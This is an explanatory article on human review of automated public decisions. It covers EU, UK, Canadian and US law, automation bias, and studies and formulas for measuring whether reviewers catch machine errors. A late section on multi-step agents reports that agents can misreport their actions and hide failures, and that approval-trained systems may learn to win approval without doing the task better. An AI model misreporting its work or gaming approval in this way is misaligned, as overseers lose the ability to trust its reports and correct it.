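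A reviewer may also be there to carry liability. Crootof and colleagues think this can be legitimate if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these she is a "liability sponge", a term from Elish and Tim Hwang. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the American destroyer *McCain*, where a touchscreen system let sailors pass control of the steering between stations. The system showed which station had control in such small type that neither helmsman noticed the wrong one was steering, and the ship collided with another vessel. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

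Regulators may also require a human reviewer to slow the system down, so that it cannot send out a thousand wrong refusals overnight. The remaining purposes are to link the system to its users, to protect jobs, and to show that somebody has done something about automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many reviewers currently serve mainly this last purpose.

The same reviewer can succeed at one of these jobs and fail at another. Suppose the city agency's caseworker spends two months on the files and changes nothing. She has done well at slowing the system down but has probably failed at correcting its errors, though the agency can't be sure without knowing how many of the model's refusals were wrong. If her job was to give reasons, the agency should judge her by her letters.

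When regulators notice that software is bad at context, they usually add a human, who is good at context, and expect the combination to have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". But the human's job changes to watching a machine, and people are poor at staying alert while they do that.

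### The GDPR's ban and its exceptions

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the current law as a general ban with listed exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and includes safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

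If the city agency were in the EU, a refusal of home care would almost certainly count as significant. Because the agency uses health data, which the GDPR specially protects, it could automate the whole decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent is doubtful when the applicant needs a carer and has nowhere else to go. The agency could therefore ask the legislature for a statute or, much more quickly, employ a reviewer so that the decision is no longer solely automated.

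Article 22 does not define "solely", but guidelines from the European data protection authorities partly fill this gap. Under them, a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, and an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* claims that there is no guidance on what counts as a significant effect or on how to judge the quality of a human review. That claim is too strong given these guidelines, but they set no minimum time per file and no test of whether reviewers notice errors.

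An organisation must be able to show that it complies with the GDPR, and it must assess the risks in advance when it systematically evaluates people to make significant decisions about them. A breach of Article 22 can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the person affected can claim compensation. Each member state decides whether its authorities may fine public bodies, so a city agency may face no fine.

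### When the score is already the decision

In the city agency's process, the reviewer sees a case only after it has been scored. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar sequence in case C-634/21, decided in December 2023. Schufa, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the result to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, that person asked Schufa how it had arrived at the score. Schufa gave only general information and argued that the banks, not Schufa, made the decisions.

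The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the bank usually couldn't explain the score because it wouldn't have the information.

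Suppose a contractor scores applicants for home care and the city's caseworker signs the letters. If she follows the ranking in 990 of 1,000 cases, the contractor may already have made an automated decision before she opens a file. If she departs from it in 100 cases, the answer is less clear, because the court gave no percentage. The ruling is also easier to apply when one organisation calculates the scores and another acts on them. If the city did both, an applicant would more naturally argue that the caseworker's involvement was only token.

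In February 2025, the same court ruled on what a person can learn about such a decision (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit too weak. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from the customer's data. A mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step would not meet this requirement, because few people could understand either. It might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the protected material to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

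An applicant for home care could use this ruling to find out that the model predicts hospital admissions, and then challenge that choice of target variable. But the GDPR guarantees this information only for decisions that fall under Article 22. An agency that adds a reviewer may therefore have to tell the applicant less about the model, even if the reviewer knows nothing about how it works.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

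In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and would loosen the test for when a contract makes automation necessary. An insurer or lender could then automate a decision even if its staff were able to make it.

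The governments of the member states, negotiating as the Council of the EU, appear to have rejected this part. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported in March 2026 that a draft of their first compromise no longer contained it. In June, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the presidency, which chairs the talks, listed 17 simplification measures on data protection and cookies, none of which changes Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes that position's coverage of research, pseudonymised data and data breaches, but mentions no change to automated decisions.

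Article 22 therefore remains unchanged for now. Talks with the European Parliament will start only when it has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to listed high-risk uses, whether or not a human makes the final decision. These include AI that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The list also covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, and sorting patients in emergencies. The city agency's model would fall under the Act with or without a caseworker. A committee's points table probably would not, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, but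 the GDPR covers both the table and the model.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the company that supplies the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

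At the city agency, this would make it easier to determine who is responsible for some failures. If the contractor's screen shows the caseworker only "58, refuse" and no way to interpret the number, the contractor has probably breached Article 14. If the screen is good but her manager forbids overrides, the agency has breached Article 26, because she lacks authority. If she is allowed three minutes per file, a breach is less clear. A court could decide that she lacked the necessary support, but neither article mentions time.

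An agency can also meet the requirement that reviewers be aware of automation bias on paper, by showing them a yearly slide about it, but they may still follow the system's recommendation. When a system identifies people by their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 of the Act generally requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no similar requirement for refusing a benefit, so one reviewer is enough for the amputee's file.

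Users must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helped decide their case. Before first using a system, public bodies must assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe how humans will oversee it. A person affected by a significant decision can demand an explanation of the system's role, even if a human made the decision, which partly closes the gap in the GDPR's right to information. Suppliers and users who breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though member states decide how far this applies to public authorities.

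None of this binds the city agency yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but on 29 June the EU adopted a law that postponed them. It follows the agreement reported in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, which moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, an applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

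### Britain, Canada and American federal agencies

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general ban on automating significant decisions with permission to do so if the organisation informs the person, lets them comment on and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. The old restriction still applies to decisions that use specially protected data, including health data. A British home-care agency would therefore need explicit consent or a legal basis, while a housing office that scored applicants only on rent and income could automate the decision.

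The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, which should make it harder to rely on a signature alone. However, a minister can declare by regulation that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement. Such regulations could set a clear standard or approve weak review for a whole sector.

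Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the human's role on the decision's potential impact. It binds federal departments and covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it, so adding a reviewer does not exempt a system. Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire that assigns it an impact level, and publishes the result. Levels range from I, for minor effects that are easy to reverse, to IV, for very serious and irreversible ones. The system may decide alone at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

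This is more selective than a single rule for every decision, and outsiders can check the published questionnaire. But the department answers the questions about its own project and gets credit for planned safeguards. That credit can lower a project near the boundary from level III to level II, which doesn't require a human decision. The government handles breaches through its internal management rules, which don't include fines. The directive also doesn't apply to the provinces, which run most home care.

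In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This can include decisions that an official signs. Agencies must test a high-impact system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

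Withdrawing permission to operate a harmful system is a more direct remedy than a fine. But the memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it does not govern a state's home-care programme or a private insurer. States are writing their own rules, and some require a clinician to take part when an insurer refuses treatment. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as states developing rules for government AI based on inventories, impact assessments and duties of human review.

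| Regime | Trigger | Human role | Evidence | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Steps in on request when the exception is contract or consent | Proof of compliance, prior risk assessment | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, plus compensation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 for public benefits) | Listed high-risk use | Competent, trained overseer with authority to override | Logs, rights assessment by public bodies | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
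| UK Act of 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Steps in on request | Proof of compliance, prior risk assessment | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, plus compensation |
| Canadian directive | Federal system that assists or replaces an official's judgment | Makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Published impact assessment | Internal government measures |
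| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal AI that is a principal basis for a high-impact decision | Oversees the system, with an appeal for those affected | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring | End of use, unless waived |

### The reviewer in name only

The GDPR and the UK Act give an organisation a reason to add a human reviewer whether or not the reviewer is useful, because the restrictions on solely automated decisions no longer apply if the reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful. The guidelines and the British definition rule out token reviewers, but somebody has to show that a particular reviewer is a token one. A refused applicant sees a letter with a caseworker's name at the bottom. She can't tell from it whether the caseworker handled forty files that morning or whether a manager discouraged overrides. The agency holds those records, and the applicant needs some reason for suspicion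 before she will ask a regulator or a court to look at them.

The number of overrides is a poor measure of whether human review is genuine. If the caseworker changes none of 1,000 results, she may be following the machine blindly, or the results may all be right. A court that treated a low override rate as proof of a sham would encourage the agency to override results just to raise the rate. A manager could tell the caseworker to swap 20 applicants near the threshold each year, and the file would then show an active reviewer, although the swaps might not help anyone with a stronger claim.

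Spatola warns against confusing human presence with human judgment, and cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that the legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple. The law has to classify each decision as one or the other, but people rely on machines to varying degrees. For example, a caseworker may think hard about each file on Monday but hardly at all by Friday.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds a related fault in UK and EU law, which focuses on certain arrangements that may not achieve what lawmakers want. It also finds that failures often have causes outside the reviewer's control, and warns against making the reviewer a scapegoat. Article 26 of the AI Act helps by placing the duty on the organisation that appoints the reviewer. It would help more if it also specified when a reviewer has too many files to do the job.

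### Influence before the review

Software can determine the outcome of a case without recommending anything. Suppose the city agency replaces its ranking with a program that condenses each 60-page file to half a page. The caseworker spends ten minutes on every summary and reaches her own view. She refuses one applicant without knowing about three falls at night, which the program left out and which should have changed her decision. Nobody would describe the refusal as solely automated, and the caseworker did everything the guidelines ask of a reviewer.

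The Schufa ruling applies to an earlier output, such as a score, only when the later decision draws strongly on it. It is unclear whether a summary would count, especially one that leads to a refusal in some cases and a place in others. The AI Act may cover the program, but it exempts some tools that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption does not apply if the tool profiles people, and the agency and the applicant could dispute whether summarising someone's health counts as profiling.

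A law can have a wider trigger. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which protects people who work through apps, provides for human review of decisions "taken or supported" by automated systems (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026, *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*). Under that wording, the refused applicant could ask for a review without proving that the caseworker's judgment was a formality. Canada's directive also covers systems that only assist with a decision. But software now supports nearly every office decision, so a rule this wide needs some way to exclude trivial uses. Canada's impact levels are one attempt to do this.

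Even a wide trigger achieves little if the second reviewer reads the same summary. She would have to open the original file or speak to the applicant to find the missing falls. Neither Article 22 nor the AI Act explicitly requires this, although the guidelines on Article 22 come close by calling for an assessment of all the relevant data.

### Little proof that review works

These regimes mostly require evidence about the system and the paperwork around it. An agency can show that it assessed the risks, kept the logs, trained the caseworker and gave her an override button, even if she misses nearly every wrong refusal. The American memorandum requires tests before use, which is stricter than requiring a description of the process, but testing the model's accuracy does not measure what the reviewer adds. Even the GDPR, which requires organisations to demonstrate compliance, lets them choose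 what to demonstrate.

Spatola proposes testing whether staff can still detect the system's failures after using it for some time, and monitoring how much they come to rely on it. The city agency could run such a test cheaply by mixing 40 old files in which experts agree that the model was wrong into the caseworker's ordinary work, and counting how many she corrects. If she corrects 30, the agency has some evidence that review works for errors of that kind. If she corrects four, it knows that her review protects very few applicants. It should also count the correct results she changes, since a reviewer who overrides everything would correct all 40. No regime in the table sets a pass mark for such a test.

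Ben Green, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, argues that requirements for human review often lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms without fixing them. Crootof and colleagues would instead have regulators set requirements for the people and the machine as a single system, as they say regulators have done successfully for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. For home care, a regulator could limit the share of wrongful refusals after review and let the agency decide how best to stay below that limit, whether through a better form, more time for caseworkers or a different model. The regulator would first have to define a wrongful refusal, which is difficult when there are only 200 places and 800 people must go without.

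## How often reviewers catch the machine's errors

A regulator that capped wrongful refusals would need to know how many of them a reviewer prevents and how many she causes. For yes-or-no decisions, this comes down to three rates. Let e be the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, h the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and f the share of its right outputs that she overrides. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output puts it right and overriding a right one makes it wrong. She therefore corrects e × h of all cases and spoils (1 − e) × f of them. Review improves accuracy only if she corrects more than she spoils, which means

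h / f > (1 − e) / e.

The more accurate a model is, the more selective its reviewer has to be to improve on it. Suppose the city agency's model is wrong about 10% of its 1,000 applicants, and the caseworker overrides half of the wrong outputs and a tenth of the right ones. She corrects 50 errors and introduces 90, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, even though she is five times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. To raise accuracy, she would have to be more than nine times as likely. That ratio would have to exceed 49 if the model were wrong in only 2% of cases, and 1.5 if it were wrong in 40%.

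More than half of her overrides have to be right, but in the example only 50 of 140 are.

Telling a reviewer to override the model more often may make things worse. The table compares four invented reviewers who work with the same model and the same 1,000 applicants.

| Reviewer | h | f | Errors corrected | Right results spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 90% |
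| Overrides only when nearly sure | 30% | 2% | 30 | 18 | 91.2% |
| The caseworker above | 50% | 10% | 50 | 90 | 86% |
| Overrides on any suspicion | 70% | 25% | 70 | 225 | 74.5% |

A reviewer who confirms everything costs the agency her salary and changes nothing. Review makes decisions less accurate than the machine's own only if reviewers make mistaken overrides. In signal detection theory, psychologists distinguish how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily she acts on a suspicion. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply this theory to human oversight. A manager's instruction can change how readily a reviewer acts, but the reviewer needs better information or more skill to tell the cases apart.

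Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, but the agency may not. Suppose it considers missing someone in need four times as bad as wasting a place. If the caseworker's 50 corrections all help people in need, and her 90 mistakes all send carers to people who could have managed without one, she prevents 200 units of harm and causes 90, so her review is worth having even though it lowers accuracy. This holds only if there are spare places. If there are only 200 places, each one she gives away by mistake deprives an applicant with a stronger claim of a carer.

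An agency also has to find out what the three rates are. The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to document how accurate they expect a system to be, overall and for particular groups, which gives the agency a starting figure for e. The agency has to measure h and f itself, which requires knowing which outputs were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that for an important subset of oversight tasks nobody has a stable idea of the true outcome, and concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove that automation bias has occurred. In home care, hospital records can show that a refused applicant later had a fall, but whether the refusal was wrong still depends on what the agency thinks the carers are for.

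### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias arises partly because people rely on the machine's output instead of looking for evidence. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes a standard description of the bias, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The output also affects what people notice when they do look. If the caseworker sees a score of 38 before she opens a file, she is more likely to notice that the applicant cooks for himself and to overlook his falls. Sterz and colleagues call this anchoring, and give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score and then pays more attention to evidence that agrees with it.

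Some of this failure to check is reasonable. If the machine is wrong in one file out of 50, a busy reviewer gains little by checking all 50 and can usually put the time to better use. If she skips checks and sees no harm for a while, she may develop what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A caseworker who never hears what happened to the people she refused will rarely see any harm.

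Time pressure has a similar effect. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI system had graded, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look at borderline cases, or to work out where the AI tended to award undeserved points. The study examined how people approach the task and what they want from an interface, so it does not provide a value for h, but it suggests that checking a long list of finished work can reduce a reviewer's motivation.

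People can also lose the skill that the check requires. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the less able they are to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to current AI and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Experience may not protect people. In Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, the more experienced ones benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they performed worse than inexperienced colleagues, which Dell'Acqua compared to falling asleep at the wheel.

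An agency can easily count how many files a caseworker closes in a day, but it has no statistic for the errors she misses. Spatola argues that tight deadlines, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational, both mentally and socially, for staff to rely on the machine. Critics say much the same about the doctors who review claims for American health insurers. Even a rule that looks like good accountability can lower h. If the caseworker has to file a report when she overrides a score but not when she confirms one, Sterz and colleagues expect that she may let doubtful scores stand for fear that she could not justify changing them.

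### People and machines in experiments

In some of the best-known early experiments, in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict how defendants would behave, with the help of a risk score. The participants did worse than the score alone, and they were poor at judging both the score's accuracy and their own.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, which allows comparison between tests with different scales. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever of people or AI did better alone by 0.23. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination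 beat both, by 0.46, but where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

Which of these numbers matters depends on the decision. An agency giving its caseworkers software for the first time should compare caseworkers using the software with caseworkers alone, and can expect an improvement. A legislature adding a reviewer to a machine that would otherwise decide alone should compare the reviewer and machine together with the machine alone. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which closely resembles the arrangement most review laws are written for.

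One set of experiments in their sample shows the difference well, because the AI was right 73% of the time in each task and the interface and pool of participants were the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. For every 1,000 reviews, they changed 40 more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Their hypothesis fits the formula, because it implies that h/f rises with skill.

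The same three researchers later produced a version for generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, with little human involvement. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure uses only 171 of 1,955 measurements, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so extraction errors may remain. They also left out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so the 2024 analysis is a better guide to tools that produce risk scores. Both analyses average over very different experiments, many of them outside offices, so neither can predict how one caseworker will do.

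Reviewers are also supposed to catch discrimination, which measures of accuracy may not reveal. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers then trained models to predict who did well. Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to in 12 pairs of these people, and the professional's pay depended on how a chosen person had performed.

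About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told users which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals followed both models equally often. Those without AI favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model led professionals to discriminate against women instead. The fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

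Gaudeul and colleagues report finding algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow the machine, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following either model, yet they picked the recommended person only about 55% of the time even when the model clearly preferred one of the two. They overrode the models often, but their overrides had little to do with whether the model was fair. Similarly, the overrides of a caseworker whose h equals her f are unrelated to whether the machine is right, and they improve accuracy only if it is wrong more than half the time. The sums of money were small and the choices artificial, but in follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described real work in similar terms. They put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and wanted guidance on when to override and feedback on how their decisions turned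 out.

Practice with a machine does not necessarily teach people when to distrust it. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Spatola's research suggests that reliance can grow with use. He found that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it missed even obvious errors. His summary gives no sample sizes or rates, so the size of the effect is unclear. Still, a trial in the first week may overstate how well staff will catch errors after years of using the system.

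### Reviewers at work

Field studies are rarer, and some are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software suggested 100 candidates to the recruiter, who could use or ignore the list before searching the CV database. Recruiters could not see candidates' names, photos or gender. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women reached the final list by the rate for men, so 1 means parity.

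If Jobindex had simply contacted the software's top suggestions, the ratio would have been 0.699. Recruiters who ignored the suggestions reached 0.813, and those who looked at them first reached 0.854. In the second group, the ratio was 0.791 for candidates taken from the software's list and 0.876 for those the recruiters then found through their own search. So the recruiters improved on the list when they picked from it, but they did best when they could look beyond it. A caseworker who can only confirm or reject a score cannot do that second search.

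The recruiters chose when to consult the software, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed. The ratio measures the balance between women and men, and a fairer list is not necessarily more accurate. Jobindex also doesn't know who got the jobs.

The best evidence that reviewers can recognise wrong scores comes from De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), a study of an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families. The screeners, who decide which calls to investigate, were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval, so h was higher than f in the formula. This alone does not prove that their overrides improved accuracy, but it shows that they did not simply follow every score.

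In Poland's job centres, by contrast, advisers rarely changed the category that the algorithm had given a jobseeker. This is unsurprising, since some managers had discouraged or prohibited overrides. A low override rate puts a ceiling on h, though it could also mean that the algorithm was nearly always right. If reviewers override a share o of all outputs, they cannot have corrected more errors than that, so h is at most o / e. For example, if advisers change 1% of the categories and the algorithm is wrong in 10% of cases, they catch at most a tenth of its errors, even if every change they make is right.

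American bail judges have wide discretion, but using it does not always improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that most of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while a minority did better. An average over all the judges would hide that minority. The Parliament Magazine's researchers point to studies in which human oversight failed to prevent discriminatory decisions in policing, medicine and felony sentencing.

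These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the reviewers had different information. The hotline screeners had information besides the score, including what the caller had said, and the Danish recruiters could search the whole database, but the people who judged hotel reviews had no second source. The Polish advisers met the jobseekers and may well have known things the algorithm didn't, but many could not act on them. Extra information doesn't always help, since a judge who sees the defendant in court may be misled by a nervous manner that is unrelated to the risk. The studies also measure different things. A recruiter can make a list fairer without making it more accurate, and a screener can spot wrong scores while also overriding too many right ones.

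The surveys that Wilson and colleagues call for could count overrides, but the counts would be far more useful if someone also tracked what happened to the people affected.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues offer a way to identify a weak review before anyone has measured how well it works. They treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight, and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

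A reviewer needs causal power, meaning she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. An override button that her manager forbids her to press is only a "pseudo-option". She also needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. A caseworker who sees only the form lacks this when the form is wrong. The third condition is self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take that away, and so can a job too dull for anyone to concentrate on. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the other interests involved. An official who overrides scores to keep out a minority meets the first three conditions but not this one.

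The first three conditions are essentially the usual ones for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues conclude that a reviewer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. On this account, a reviewer who means well but cannot be effective is not morally responsible for the result, even if her job description assigns her that responsibility. This is uncomfortable for organisations that use a reviewer as a moral crumple zone.

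The conditions can affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone that crashed, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. These findings concern only how participants felt, and those without a choice may have known just as much. But a caseworker who thinks her review won't affect the outcome has little reason to read the file closely.

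Conflicting duties can undermine a reviewer's intention to catch errors, and an agency can easily overlook this. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must invite the best candidates and also check the software for unfairness. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, her duties conflict. A caseworker who must protect the budget and also look for wrongful refusals faces the same conflict.

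All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. The list is therefore better for finding faults in a review than for proving that it works. A rested, well-informed and conscientious caseworker with full authority could still have an h of 50% and an f of 10%, so both would have to be measured.

### When the machine takes many steps

Most of this research concerns a machine that produces one output for a person to check. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, give the reviewer more to check. An agent at the city agency might request hospital records, decide which are relevant, fill in gaps on the form, calculate a score and draft the letter. If it took 20 steps per file and got each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of files would contain at least one error.

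The agency could make the caseworker approve every step, but 1,000 applicants would then require 20,000 approvals. People tend to stop paying attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue." If she approves only the finished letter, she may never learn that the agent took a missing record to mean that nothing had happened. The agent's own account may not help, because agents can misreport what drove their actions and hide failures.

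Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train systems on people's approval, and a tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly. If the developer treats that approval as a success, the next version may produce more confident summaries that are easier to skim. The system then gets better at obtaining approval without getting better at the task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and it presents this loop as a possibility. Much of its evidence comes from programmers who supervise coding agents and from older research on automation. A caseworker can't test a refusal the way a programmer can test code by running it.

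### Ways to improve the review

If a score distorts how the caseworker reads a file, she can read the file and write down her own decision before she sees the score, then decide whether to change it. Sterz and colleagues say that making people think about a case before they decide seems to partly counter anchoring, though users accept such systems less readily. The written record also shows how often the score changed her decision. If she does this for every applicant, the software saves her no work, but a random sample of 100 files would take only 50 hours at half an hour each. The sample would also help the agency compare its caseworkers' unaided decisions with the machine's, and that comparison made the largest difference in the 2024 meta-analysis.

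The hidden test with 40 old files would measure h directly. Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors canaries, and suggest that an organisation respond to missed ones with a break, a change of task or retraining. Forty files give only a rough estimate. If the caseworker catches 20, her true h could plausibly be anywhere between about 35% and 65%. The agency needs even more correct files to estimate f, because small differences in f matter. With an h of 50% and a model that is wrong 10% of the time, review helps at an f of 5% and does harm at 6%. Even 400 correct files would estimate f only to within about two percentage points. The test may also overestimate her h, since planted errors make mistakes more common than in ordinary work, and people look harder when they keep finding something. Old files are safer than live ones, because a planted refusal that she misses must never reach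 a real applicant.

A cheaper approach is to watch for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this but acknowledge that it is workplace surveillance, and that staff may start changing how they work to score well on the measure. A caseworker who knows that the agency times her can leave a file open while she does something else.

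Evidence on whether AI explanations help is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference to how human-AI combinations performed compared with the better of the human or the AI alone. In the 2026 update, AI improved on the performance of people alone by more when its output came with an explanation, though this result was exploratory. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that may account for some of the inconsistency. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when checking the explanation takes less effort than doing the task and people have a reason to check. An explanation that lists 30 weighted factors would not meet those conditions for a reviewer who has three minutes per file.

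Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people can become better at spotting a system's errors after seeing them in training. Mitchell and colleagues would have reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI to keep their skills. They would also rotate staff between tasks and remove targets that reward volume.

The agency can also change which files the caseworker sees. Suppose it sends her only the 200 about which the model is least certain, and the model is wrong about 60 of them. Her review now improves accuracy if the ratio h/f exceeds 2.3. With the same h of 50% and f of 10%, she corrects 30 errors and spoils 14 correct results, so accuracy across all 1,000 applicants rises from 90% to 91.6%, whereas it fell to 86% when she reviewed everything. She would probably do less well on these files, because cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. The other 800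 files also still contain 40 errors that nobody looks at. The amputee's file could easily be among them, because a clear entry of no foot problems would not lower the model's certainty.

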